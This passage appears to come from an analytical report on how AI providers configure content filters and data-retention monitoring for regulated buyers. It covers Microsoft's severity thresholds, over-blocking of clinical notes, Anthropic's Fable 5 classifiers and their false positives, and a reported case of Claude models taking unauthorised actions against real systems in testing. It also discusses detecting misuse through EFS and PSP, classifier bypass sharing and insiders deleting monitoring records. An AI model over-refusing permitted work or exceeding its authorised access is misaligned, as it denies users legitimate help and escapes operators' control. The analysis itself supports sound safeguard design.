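Microsoft's filters on Foundry grade text by severity, not by probability. For hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, a classifier rates each text safe, low, medium or high. By default, Microsoft blocks prompts and answers rated medium or high in any of the four categories. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* lists the alternatives, which a buyer can choose separately for each category, and for prompts and answers:

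| Setting | What the filter blocks | Who can choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | Low, medium and high severity | Every customer |
| Medium threshold (default) | Medium and high severity | Every customer |
| High threshold | High severity only | Every customer |
| Label only | Nothing, but the buyer receives the ratings | Approved customers |
| Off | Nothing | Approved customers |

The names are easy to misread because the threshold is the lowest severity that the filter blocks. "High" is therefore the loosest setting open to everyone, but Microsoft's guide to severity levels wrongly labels it the most restrictive. Microsoft also advises buyers to start strict by choosing "higher severity thresholds", which would start them at the loosest setting. The insurer should send a few test prompts after every change to check that the filter became stricter or looser as intended.

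The default self-harm threshold is awkward for health claims. Microsoft classes medical contexts and accidental injuries as "safe". "Low" includes personal experiences of self-harm, such as seeking professional help, but "medium" also includes personal experiences of self-harm or suicide, so a caller's account of his son's injury could fall on either side of the threshold. "High" includes seeking advice on ways to die, so the father who asks how many painkillers would be dangerous might be blocked even at the loosest ordinary setting.

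The insurer can still learn a lot before it asks for special permission. Microsoft can return severity ratings even for content that the chosen threshold lets through. In a trial with the high threshold, the insurer could collect the texts rated medium and have a clinician read them to see how many the default would have wrongly blocked.

Buyers can also create several filter configurations and name one in each request, which overrides the deployment-wide setting for that request. The insurer could use a looser configuration for claims handlers and the default for policyholders. Its software would have to choose the configuration based on the user's verified role, and a mistake in that code could give everyone the looser filter.

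### What the filters may not check

In an ordinary chat, Microsoft's four harm filters check the latest user message. If someone spreads a harmful request over several messages, the last one might look harmless, although the filter on the answer could still catch it. Microsoft trained and tested the text filters on eight languages, including English, Spanish and Chinese, and warns that quality may vary in others.

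The filters can also fail to run. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filtering system is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered and the response carries an error message. An application that ignores the message will show the unfiltered answer. The insurer should program its policyholder assistant to withhold any answer that arrives with this error.

Separate classifiers look for jailbreaks and copyrighted text. In the classic version of Foundry, these are on by default. Every customer can turn them off without approval, but doing so can forfeit Microsoft's copyright indemnity. A detector for malicious instructions hidden in documents is off by default. The insurer would need this detector if its assistant read letters or files from outside the company, and would have to mark those documents in the prompt so that the detector could find them.

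### Delayed filtering

Many assistants stream their answers, showing the words as the model produces them. By default, Microsoft holds back each chunk of text until the filter has checked it. For faster streaming, a buyer can choose an asynchronous filter, which checks the text after the user has started to see it. In *Content streaming*, Microsoft promises a warning within about 1,000 characters of the offending text.

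A thousand characters is roughly 170 words, longer than many complete answers. A policyholder could read what dose is lethal before the warning arrived, and deleting the text from the screen would not undo that. The insurer's assistant is a public chatbot in a regulated industry, for which Microsoft recommends the default mode.

### Who may turn filters off

Only customers and partners that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme may apply to turn off the four harm filters or to label content without blocking it. In late 2025, Microsoft said that no new customers could gain this "managed" status. A small psychiatric clinic may therefore be unable to apply, even if it has a stronger case than a large insurer.

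Approval covers only the content filters. Turning off abuse monitoring takes a separate approval, and every customer remains bound by Microsoft's code of conduct.

Over the past three years Microsoft has given ordinary customers more control over its content filters. *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service* (Zarfati, 2023) said that all customers could set the filters looser than the default, when previously they could only make them stricter. Microsoft first planned to offer asynchronous filtering only to approved customers with certain uses, such as summarisation and search. Its *Content filtering* page still listed that restriction in 2024, but the company now offers the feature to everyone. In 2024 Microsoft kept the filters fixed on OpenAI's new reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, but by the end of 2025 it allowed changes on all the OpenAI models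 it hosted.

This history supports the claim that buyers' needs lead providers to loosen safeguards, since Zarfati presented the first change as a response to customers' needs. Microsoft gradually loosened the ordinary settings, but it kept the approval rule for turning filters off, so most buyers cannot remove the minimum level of filtering.

### The case for looser filters

Some people need material for their jobs that filters are designed to block. Content moderators must read abuse to remove it, and investigators must summarise descriptions of crimes. Security researchers study attacks to prevent them.

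Clinicians have an especially good case for adjusting filters because omissions from a medical record can be dangerous. In *Azure OpenAI*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Müller (2025) described a tool that wrote up notes for psychiatrists and psychologists. The filter blocked routine phrases such as "no self-injury intentions", even after his team had loosened the settings as far as it could and asked for an exception. These phrases record that the clinician checked for a risk, so the team could not leave them out. Müller said his team would have to change provider if Microsoft could not solve the problem.

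The two moderators who replied suggested that clinicians review or edit the text before sending it to the model. That would keep the filter in place but use up some of the time the tool was meant to save. One also suggested starting each note with a label marking it as clinical. The label might help the classifier interpret an ambiguous phrase, but anyone could type it, so a provider can't safely treat it as proof of who is writing.

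The same moderator listed what Microsoft generally expects from a clinical customer that wants an exception: a signed agreement on health data, verified identities for clinicians, audit logs, patient consent, secure storage, and a way to keep unfiltered text away from everyone else. This is informal guidance, not a published test. Most of the list concerns who will use the model and see the results, rather than the wording of the notes.

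### Google, Amazon and OpenAI's policy-based classifier

Providers use similar words for settings that work differently. As of late 2025, the main options compared as follows:

| System | What the threshold or rule refers to | Default | Effect of choosing "high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry | Severity of the content | Blocks medium and above | Blocks least, among the ordinary settings |
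| Google Gemini API | Probability that the content is harmful | Adjustable filters off for newer Gemini models | Blocks only when harm is very likely |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Confidence that the content is harmful | No guardrail until the buyer adds one | Blocks most, including low-confidence detections |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | A policy that the buyer writes | The buyer sets it up | Not applicable |

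A filter based on probability can let through severe text if it scores the text as unlikely to be harmful, and one based on severity can block text whose severity it overestimates. An insurer that switched from Microsoft to Amazon and kept its filters on "high" would go from the loosest ordinary setting to the strictest. Even switching from Microsoft to Google with the default settings could unintentionally remove a layer of filtering.

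Google's adjustable categories are harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content. None covers only self-harm, so a buyer that wants to allow more content on that subject may have to loosen a broader category. Google blocks some material, such as content that endangers children, whatever settings the buyer chooses.

Amazon, like Microsoft, lets customers choose whether text is checked before or after the user sees it. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, checking first is the default and is more accurate, but it delays the answer.

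In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that classify text according to a written policy. The user supplies the policy and the text, and the model reasons about how the policy applies before classifying the text. An insurer, for example, could write, "Allow records of self-harm, including denials and past attempts. Block any answer that gives a method or a lethal dose." It could later change the rule by editing a sentence, without retraining the model.

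This approach suits cases like Müller's, in which a fixed classifier mistakes a clinical denial for a threat. But it is slower than an ordinary classifier, and OpenAI has said that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better. The approach also doesn't replace Microsoft's filters, because the insurer's own classifier cannot restore a transcript that Foundry has already blocked. It is more useful as an extra check after the insurer has loosened a filter.

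### Measured rates of over-blocking

Few statistics on over-blocking are public, and those that are can be hard to compare. Microsoft's filtering overview explains the categories and error codes but gives no error rates. The 60% failure rate Donoher reported came from repeated attempts at a single document.

In early 2025, Anthropic reported that a set of classifiers aimed mainly at questions about dangerous weapons raised refusals in a sample of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about four more conversations in every thousand. A filter can evidently cause most users little disruption when its subject is narrow and few people ask about it. The insurer's self-harm filter covers a subject that comes up every day, so its over-blocking rate is likely to be much higher.

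The insurer can measure its own blocking rate. If the default filter blocks 40 of 500 randomly chosen transcripts, the rate is 8%, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. Someone then has to read the 40 blocked transcripts, because the filter may have been right to block a few of them.

### The Fable 5 classifiers

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with a safety filter that buyers could not adjust. Fable 5 is the same model as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but with added classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, and Anthropic tells the user.

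A weaker answer is often more useful than a refusal, so each false positive does less harm. This lowers *B* in the earlier formula, so a stricter threshold makes sense. Anthropic accepted that the classifiers would catch harmless requests, and said it preferred to release the model early with overly broad safeguards. It redirected most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones.

The company reported that the classifiers stepped in during fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes requests that Anthropic meant to redirect, so it doesn't measure over-blocking. It also averages over very different users. If biologists accounted for 2% of sessions and nearly all of theirs triggered the classifiers, the average would rise by only about two points, but the biologists would hardly be able to use the new model for their work.

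Developers complained of false positives on ordinary programming. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology website, cites reports of this with backend code and software built around language models, but notes that nobody had independently measured how often it happened. Anthropic changed the safeguards around 11 June, two days after the launch. According to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), developers welcomed seeing more of what the classifiers did but still worried about false positives. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that Fable 5 was also designed to give worse answers about building cutting-edge AI.

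Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) points out that buyers depend on these classifiers while Anthropic alone sets their scope and sensitivity. Forrester, a technology research and advisory firm, also expects security teams to start sharing prompts that get around the classifiers. If Forrester is right, a filter that blocks too much legitimate work can become less effective, because it gives skilled, well-meaning people a reason to look for jailbreaks.

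### The September changes

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports the company's figure of 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. A security team that used to have 50 harmless requests redirected each week would expect about 20 if its work were typical. Anthropic's safety report for the model says that the classifiers still trigger more often than those on its Opus 5 model, and that the company chose a wide safety margin because the new model is better at hacking.

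Customers' complaints probably influenced the change. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) presents the release as an answer to customers' concerns. But Anthropic had planned from the start to reduce false positives, so the complaints may only have made the change more urgent.

A provider can reduce false positives without weakening a safeguard by building a classifier that separates harmful from harmless requests more accurately. It can also reduce them by raising the threshold for blocking, which lets more harm through. To tell which it did, an outsider would need the rate of missed harm before and after the change. Anthropic reports that it found no critical-severity jailbreak in Fable 5.1, which is reassuring but doesn't give that rate. The case shows that a provider can respond to buyers by improving a filter without giving them control of it.

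Anthropic also says the traffic it keeps for 30 days helps it find and reduce false positives. A buyer that wants both zero retention and fewer wrongful blocks is therefore asking the provider to fix mistakes it cannot examine later.

### Vetted access

A provider can loosen a filter only for users it has vetted. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5, which it offered without the cybersecurity safeguards to selected defenders and infrastructure companies. According to Forrester, the programme had about 50 partners in April 2026 and 150 in June. Anthropic also planned a version for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones.

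Vetting users helps because a request is less likely to be malicious when fewer of the people who might send it are attackers. Suppose an attacker is 200 times as likely as an honest user to request a working exploit. If one public user in 10,000 is an attacker, the chance that such a request is malicious is about 2%. If vetting reduces the share of attackers to one in a million, the chance is about 0.02%. With a threshold of 1%, the filter should block the request from a public user and allow it from a vetted one.

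The benefit depends on how good the vetting is and on whether unapproved people can get into an approved account. Some honest people will also be left out. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 With Lower Costs and Fewer False Positives* (2026) reports that Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1, the September version, to companies and individuals in the United States. A hospital abroad might face the same attackers as an American one and have no way to apply. Forrester thinks the gap between organisations with access and those without it is already widening.

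Vetting users also doesn't stop a model from misbehaving on its own. TechSpot reports that earlier Claude models took unauthorised actions against real systems during tests with unusually permissive cybersecurity settings. Anthropic paused its external tests and added containment and monitoring before resuming them. The models misbehaved even though the testers were trustworthy, so a vetted customer who gets looser safeguards also needs limits on what the model can access.

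Vetted access can be simple for the insurer because its claims handlers already have named accounts and work under a duty of confidentiality. The insurer can give them the looser self-harm filter and keep the default for anyone who reaches the assistant through the public website.

### When two safeguards change together

Suppose the original model answers 2% of harmful requests and the filter misses 10% of those answers. Then 2% × 10% = 0.2% of harmful requests produce an answer that reaches someone. Now suppose fine-tuning makes the model answer 20% of harmful requests, a rise well within the range researchers have measured, and a looser filter misses 50% of those answers. Then 20% × 50% = 10% of harmful requests produce an answer that reaches someone.

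| | Filter misses 10% | Filter misses 50% |
|---|---|---|
| **Model answers 2%** | 0.2% | 1% |
| **Model answers 20%** | 2% | 10% |

The looser filter alone leads to five times as many harmful answers, fine-tuning alone leads to ten times as many, and the two together lead to fifty times as many. For the insurer, with 100 harmful requests a year, the combination raises the rate from one harmful answer every five years to ten every year. If separate teams approve the fine-tuning and the filter, each may find its own increase tolerable without seeing the total.

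Multiplying the two figures is exact only if the second is the filter's miss rate on this particular model's harmful answers. In practice, a team is more likely to take the miss rate from a general test set, and so to assume that the model and the filter make independent mistakes, which may not be true. A request in an unusual language or a clever disguise can get past both, and a fine-tuned model may give harmful answers in the dry style of a claim summary, which a filter might not recognise. If the filter missed 50% of harmful answers in the general test but 90% of those from the fine-tuned model, 18% of harmful requests would succeed instead of 10%.

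The full retest described earlier avoids this assumption if it includes the new filter settings, but it needs many prompts. If a test finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of independent prompts, so a team would need about 1,500 to show that the rate is no higher than 0.2%. A few hundred would be enough to reveal a rate near 10%.

### What a reviewer should see recorded

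A reviewer should be able to find out what changed and why without asking the person who changed it. For the insurer, the record might read:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Category changed | Self-harm only, from the medium to the high threshold, for prompts and answers |
| Reason | The default blocked 40 of 500 sampled transcripts; a clinician judged 38 of them legitimate |
| Users covered | Claims handlers with staff accounts; policyholders keep the default |
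| Expiry date | Six months, or earlier if the model or its training changes |
| Compensating check | A second classifier blocks methods and doses; a clinician reads 50 answers a month |

An entry such as "filters relaxed for medical use" would omit most of these details. It could cover all four categories and every user, and a later reviewer would have no figures to check. The expiry date matters because the provider may improve its classifier, as Anthropic did within three months, and the insurer may then be able to return to the default. The compensating check should catch the specific harm that the looser filter lets through, and the insurer should test it together with the fine-tuned model before any claims handler uses either.

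## Choosing data-retention terms

A looser filter lets more harmful answers through, so it becomes more important to detect them afterwards. The insurer's last request, that its provider keep no patient data, makes this harder. How much harder depends on which data-retention promise the insurer gets. Providers offer at least four, and buyers easily confuse them.

### Four promises

| Promise | What the provider gives up | What it can still do |
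|---|---|---|
| No training | Using prompts and answers to train models | Store them, scan them and let staff read them |
| No human review | Letting staff read them | Store them and analyse them with software |
| Modified abuse monitoring | Keeping them in its abuse-monitoring logs | Store them where a product feature needs them |
| Zero data retention | Storing them after the request, for the features the terms cover | Scan each request as it passes, and keep certain exceptions |

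A vendor that promises not to train on customer data may still store it. OpenAI, for example, has not trained on data from its API since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, but it logs prompts and answers by default.

OpenAI's modified abuse monitoring and its zero data retention (ZDR) both keep customers' text out of abuse-monitoring logs and require the company's approval. They differ in what the product itself stores. OpenAI's Responses API, a common way to send requests to its models, normally saves each response for at least 30 days so software can refer back to it. Under ZDR, OpenAI ignores any instruction to save a response.

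ZDR also covers only some of OpenAI's endpoints, the addresses to which software sends different kinds of request. The insurer could have its calls transcribed without OpenAI storing anything. But if it then sent the transcripts to be summarized in overnight batches, OpenAI would keep them until the insurer deleted them, even with ZDR switched on. The same applies to documents in OpenAI's hosted search and transcripts in its evaluation tool. If the insurer tested its model thoroughly, it could therefore leave transcripts of hundreds of patients' calls on OpenAI's servers.

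Under other, shorter exceptions, OpenAI may keep spoken answers for an hour and cached data on its processors for up to 24 hours. If the model calls another company's tool, that company's retention policy applies to any data the model sends it.

Anthropic's standard zero data retention terms cover its API and products that run on a customer's commercial API key, such as the coding tool Claude Code. They exclude beta products, and Anthropic can still store data to comply with the law or combat misuse.

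### Why regulated companies ask for zero retention

Banks, hospitals and law firms hold information that only certain people may see. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports as examples. A provider's employee checking a flagged conversation for misuse might have no right to read such material, whether or not there was any misuse.

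Retention also creates paperwork, because a company that lets another vendor hold its data may have to notify all its customers, change its contracts and arrange audits. Some buyers sell software to other regulated companies and have promised them that no model provider will keep their data. A change in one provider's terms can put these buyers in breach of hundreds of contracts.

The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, lets a company use an outside processor under a suitable contract. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* is therefore too sweeping when it reports that storing proprietary data violates privacy frameworks, including the GDPR. In the United States, OpenAI lets customers with a signed health-data agreement send patient information to certain endpoints even when it retains the data. For many buyers the obstacle is probably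 the cost of compliance or a promise to clients, either of which can stop them as effectively as a legal ban.

Another, simpler reason to choose zero data retention is that nobody can steal or leak a deleted transcript. This matters because a provider that stores text for hundreds of banks and hospitals is an attractive target.

### What the provider can no longer see

ZDR stops a provider from comparing a request with previous ones, as the earlier best-of-N jailbreaking example showed, or with requests from other accounts. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes a series of requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyber attack.

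A little probability shows how much the comparison is worth. Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and that an attacker is 1.5 times as likely as an honest user to send a certain kind of request, such as a question about how a login system handles errors. The odds that an account belongs to an attacker start at 1 to 9,999. Each such request multiplies them by 1.5, provided the requests are independent, so after *n* requests

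odds = 1.5ⁿ / 9,999

| Requests compared | Odds multiplied by | Probability of an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.015% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 0.08% |
| 10 | 58 | 0.6% |
| 15 | 438 | 4% |
| 20 | 3,325 | 25% |
| 30 | 191,751 | 95% |

No sensible provider would act on a single request that raises the probability that a user is dishonest from 0.01% to 0.015%. Twenty such requests from the same user would justify an investigation, although in three out of four such investigations the user would turn out to be honest.

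Real requests are less informative than this. A security engineer who asks one question about login errors will probably ask several more that afternoon, so her twenty requests might count as five independent ones. The probability that she is an attacker would then stay below 0.1%. Innocent requests also lower the probability. If the same account sends another 20 requests that are each 0.9 times as likely to come from an attacker, the probability falls from 25% to about 4%.

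Longer storage makes slow attacks easier to detect. If an attacker sends one suspicious request every two days, a 30-day store holds 15 of them, and the probability of detecting the attack is 4%. A 60-day store would hold 30, raising the probability to 95%. Thirty days is therefore a compromise that favours privacy over catching patient attackers.

A provider could discard the text and keep only a running score for each account. Anthropic already keeps its classifiers' results for ZDR customers, as described earlier. But a score records only what the classifier was built to detect at the time. Investigators can't tell from it that 300 prompts were slight rewordings of one another, and they can't recalculate it when they learn of a new kind of attack. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia of the analyst firm Greyhound Research argues that the providers disagree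 about how much original text they need in addition to such signals. He adds that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information.

*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one AI agent gave attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Anthropic has also seen criminals use credentials stolen from its enterprise customers. A thief using a bank's credentials looks like the bank to the provider, which may have to compare the account's traffic with its usual pattern to detect the thief.

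### The dispute of 2026

Anthropic's retention rule took effect on 9 June, with the release of Claude Fable 5. It applied to that model, to Mythos 5 and to any later model the company designated as similarly capable. Buyers could keep ZDR for older models, but to use the new ones they had to set up a separate workspace with retention turned on. For buyers who used Claude through Amazon or Google, the retained data stayed with those companies.

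Under the rule, nobody at Anthropic could read the data by default. When software flagged a conversation, Anthropic allowed a small group of approved reviewers to open it, and recorded each access in a log that the reviewers could not alter. It deleted unflagged data after 30 days unless the law required it to keep a copy.

Many regulated buyers still could not use the models. They objected mainly to who held the data and who might read it, and Anthropic's careful logs of staff access did not resolve this. Anthropic says the companies it spoke to generally understood why monitoring required stored data.

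On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) criticised, without naming Anthropic, recent requirements that customers let a provider keep sensitive content. OpenAI said it would continue to offer ZDR and previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), a system for comparing related requests without showing their content to its staff. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) explicitly contrasted the two companies' approaches. Buyers unhappy with Anthropic's terms could now cite OpenAI's offer.

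On 1 September, twelve weeks after the rule began, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets customers store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. It also gave eligible customers temporary ZDR on its Fable models until EFS was ready. OpenAI's preview can't fully explain this change in policy. Anthropic says it developed EFS with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as systemically important worldwide, and it could hardly have done so in the 13 days after OpenAI's post. The preview may have affected the timing or made the temporary exemption more generous.

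OpenAI began introducing PSP in phases on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the AI consultancy Convective. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 24 November that EFS had entered public beta.

Anthropic's *Covered Models* still sets a default minimum retention period of 30 days for six models, including Fable 5.2, which joined the list on 9 November. A temporary exemption covers only eligible customers' own internal business applications, and Anthropic can change or withdraw it. CX Today's headline, that Anthropic dropped its retention requirement, therefore overstates the change.

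Under this restriction, the claims handlers' summaries might qualify for the exemption because they are an internal application. The assistant that answers policyholders probably would not, so the insurer would have to let Anthropic retain data from it, obtain EFS, or use a less capable Claude model for it.

### How the two systems work

In PSP, OpenAI's classifiers check each request as before. According to Convective's account of the implementation guide, the system encrypts the prompt and answer when a classifier refers a request for further review or a sampling rule selects one. It then writes them to the customer's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft, where they expire after 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index of where each item is stored but no copy of its text. Software then looks for patterns across related requests. If it finds one, OpenAI learns the type of activity and its severity,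 while the customer gets the full alert.

EFS analyses a rolling window of the customer's traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyber or biological weapons or the use of stolen credentials. Pogorelec reports that once prompts and answers are in the customer's storage, neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy. When EFS finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team collects the case and looks up the conversations in its own records.

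| Question | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing with ZDR |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the data sit? | The buyer's cloud account, if the buyer chooses this option | The buyer's cloud account |
| Who holds the keys? | The buyer, if it chooses this option | The buyer can add its own key, without which OpenAI cannot decrypt |
| What does the software read? | A rolling window of traffic | Requests that a classifier refers or a sampling rule selects |
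| What do the provider's staff learn? | No conversation text; flags go to the buyer | The category and severity of an alert |
| Who investigates? | The buyer | The buyer, which can choose to send OpenAI evidence |
| Who can suspend access? | Anthropic enforces its usage policy, but its announcement does not say what follows if a buyer ignores a flag | OpenAI, using the alert |

Anthropic lets a buyer choose each option in the EFS column separately: its own storage, its own keys and fully automated review. A buyer that chose its own storage but forgot to choose fully automated review could keep its data in its own account without ruling out review by Anthropic's staff. None of the options changes the model's behaviour or the price of using it, though the buyer's cloud company charges for storing and moving the data.

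The company operating the safeguards can also vary by cloud platform. On Amazon Bedrock and in Google-managed deployments, the cloud company runs EFS and the data never leaves its systems. If the insurer had bought Claude through Microsoft Foundry, it would have had to wait, because EFS did not yet support that platform in late November.

The way PSP selects requests may limit what it can find. If an attacker sends 20 mildly suspicious requests, the classifiers flag none of them, and the sampling rule picks one request in ten, the software would receive two of them on average. Two such requests raise the probability of an attacker to only about 0.02%. The system therefore needs classifiers that flag mildly suspicious requests as well as obvious ones, which would put more of the buyer's text into storage. A buyer should ask for the sampling rate and the share of its traffic that the classifiers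 flag.

Storing all the traffic would put details of injuries, overdoses and family disputes from every branch of the company in one place, and the insurer would have to guard that store at least as carefully as its claims files. The storage itself would be cheap. At a million requests a year, a 30-day window holds about 82,000 conversations, which take up only about 2.5 gigabytes at 7,500 tokens each.

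### What the encryption keys protect

Encrypting the stored text with the buyer's key protects it from anyone who obtains only the file, but the monitoring software must still decrypt the text to analyse it. The promise that no employee can see the text therefore depends on what the software does with the decrypted text and on who can change the software.

Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that works on this kind of infrastructure, describes some technical protections in the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*. One is confidential computing, in which the processor keeps a program's memory encrypted so that even the people running the machine cannot read it. Another is remote attestation, in which the hardware produces signed evidence of exactly which program it is running. A buyer could refuse to release its encryption key until that evidence matched a version of the program it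 had approved.

Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems. An urgent fix for a new attack may wait for weeks if the buyer has to approve every new version, but if the provider can install updates without asking, the buyer has to trust that none of them will copy its text elsewhere.

OpenAI also offers Private Retention, in which it stores the encrypted logs on its own servers and excludes them from human review unless the law requires it. Its August post said the customer would control the keys for this kind of storage. The customer doesn't have to run its own log storage, but it can no longer cut off access by closing its own cloud account.

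### How firm OpenAI's promise is

Under its current terms, OpenAI can make a model ineligible for ZDR or modified abuse monitoring for a particular customer, as long as it tells the customer in writing beforehand. It can then move the customer to Private Retention. Its August post, though, can give the impression that OpenAI can't withdraw ZDR.

OpenAI can apply its Safety Retention terms instead of a customer's usual retention terms if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep any content its classifiers flag, and its staff may read that content. A law firm that chose OpenAI because it expected no employee ever to see its clients' documents should notice this clause, since a criminal case file flagged by mistake could trigger a review.

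The two companies' policies are thus closer than their announcements suggest. OpenAI offers ZDR to approved customers but can withdraw it for some, while Anthropic requires retention for its strongest models but can exempt some customers. The default matters a great deal to a buyer without much bargaining power, because the buyer would have to negotiate an exemption with Anthropic, whereas OpenAI may never withdraw ZDR it has already approved.

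### What Anthropic conceded

Under customer pressure, Anthropic gave up custody of the data for buyers who move to EFS. For those who choose automated review, it also gave up the right to have its own staff read the data. It can still compare requests over time, which was its original reason for requiring retention, so most of the monitoring remains in place.

Moving human review to the buyer has advantages. An insurer's security team can find out in five minutes that the employee asking about login errors is testing the company's own website, which Anthropic's reviewers could not easily have done. The buyer's staff are also more likely to have permission to read the material.

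Customers who review their own logs, however, will usually know less about attacks than the provider does. A reviewer at a provider may see the same method used against twenty customers, while a hospital's security officer sees it once. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* also warns security managers that they must now staff the alert queue. If three in four alerts are false, as in the earlier calculation, a busy team may soon start closing them unread.

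EFS also does little to resolve the earlier conflict between zero retention and reducing wrongful blocks, because Anthropic will not train its classifiers on the stored data, according to Pogorelec.

The temporary exemption was a larger concession. From 1 September, eligible customers could use Anthropic's most capable public models without 30-day retention or EFS. The public beta began twelve weeks later, and customers who have not yet moved to EFS may still be exempt. Anthropic's classifiers still checked individual requests and its enforcement systems still ran, but an attack spread over many sessions would have been much harder to find.

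This gap matters even though the exempt customers were established companies using the models internally. Anthropic's own examples of misuse include thieves using enterprise customers' credentials, and an internal account is as useful to a thief as any other. Demand from buyers weakened a safeguard, at least for a time, on models that Anthropic itself had called too risky to run without it. Anthropic could reply that refusing the exemption would have driven the same customers to OpenAI, which had not yet begun rolling out its PSP either.

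### When the buyer is the source of misuse

Sending alerts to the buyer works well when an outsider has stolen a password or a junior employee is breaking the rules, because the buyer's security team is separate from the suspect and has good reason to act. It can also work when an agent misbehaves, since a company will want to know if an agent has broken into its database.

The arrangement is much weaker if the suspect runs the security team. A system administrator who is selling access to the company's account might receive the alert about himself, and he could delete the stored conversations. PSP's guide forbids customers to delete records before the 30 days are up, and OpenAI should be able to tell from its index that a record is missing, but the text would already be gone.

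A company may also be set up for misuse from the start. Suppose a fraud ring registers a consultancy, wins approval for ZDR and uses a model to write thousands of deceptive messages, so that every alert goes to the fraudsters themselves. Under PSP, OpenAI would see the category and severity and could suspend the account. According to Help Net Security, nobody at Anthropic reads the flags that EFS sends to customers. Unless Anthropic's automated enforcement also responds to those flags, a dishonest customer could ignore them and continue the fraud.

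Even OpenAI would have to decide on limited evidence. If it suspended every account that reached a 25% probability of belonging to an attacker, it would cut off three honest customers for each attacker. On the earlier assumptions, waiting for ten more suspicious requests would make it 95% sure, but it would have answered the attacker's ten requests by then. It could also ask the customer for an explanation, and its appeal process allows customers to send the relevant conversations. But a dishonest customer could send only harmless ones, and OpenAI has no full record to compare them with.

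A provider can reduce this problem without reading any prompts. It can check who its customers are before granting zero data retention, require each customer to name two people in different departments who both receive alerts, and suspend customers who don't answer a high-severity alert by a set deadline.

### Evidence that the monitoring works

To compare EFS and PSP, a buyer needs to know how many real attacks each one detects, how soon, and how many false alerts it produces. Neither company's announcement gives these figures. A buyer's security team should also read OpenAI's technical white paper on PSP before signing, especially its appendix on Private Retention.

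OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, announces that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, four organisations that study or test AI systems, have begun evaluating its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. This work is broader than PSP but could eventually produce independent evidence about it. So far, the announcement shows only that the assessors have started. Even a good result for OpenAI's monitoring in general would not show that it works equally well when staff cannot see the text.

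A suitable test would be fairly simple. With the provider's consent, an outside team could open accounts at a willing customer and carry out 30 mock attacks, each using requests that look harmless individually and are spread over several weeks. If the system detected all 30, it could still miss up to about 10% of such attacks, by the same calculation as for safety prompts. The team should also count the false alerts from a month of the customer's ordinary work, because a system that flagged everyone would detect every attack.

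Gogia thinks verification is the hard part of these systems. He considers the design workable because security teams have long relied on derived signals. But he says PSP is not a record for forensic investigation, and that OpenAI does not present it as one. A buyer that expects to need a full account of an incident must keep its own records under either system.

### Terms to settle before signing

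*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reduces a customer's questions to where a provider stores data, how long it keeps it and what it does with it. The events of 2026 are a reason to add who can change those answers, and how quickly. For the insurer and its provider, the main terms would be:

| Term | What the insurer should get in writing | What the provider should require |
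|---|---|---|
| Scope | The models, endpoints and applications that ZDR covers | A description of each use, and notice before the insurer opens one to the public |
| Exceptions | Everything the provider keeps anyway, including flagged images, classifier results and caches | Acceptance of the exceptions that the law imposes |
| Storage and keys | Who owns the store, who holds the keys and which company runs the software | Storage settings that preserve records for the full period |
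| Human review | Whether any employee can ever read the text, and on whose authority | A way to request evidence after a serious alert |
| Alerts | What each side receives, and how soon | Two named contacts in different departments, and a deadline for replying |
| Suspension | Warning where possible, an appeal, and a person to telephone | The right to suspend at once for severe misuse |
| Changes | Written notice, and time to move to another model | The right to withdraw ZDR for stated reasons |
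| Evidence | Detection and false-alert rates, and the results of outside tests | Permission to run mock attacks on the insurer's account |

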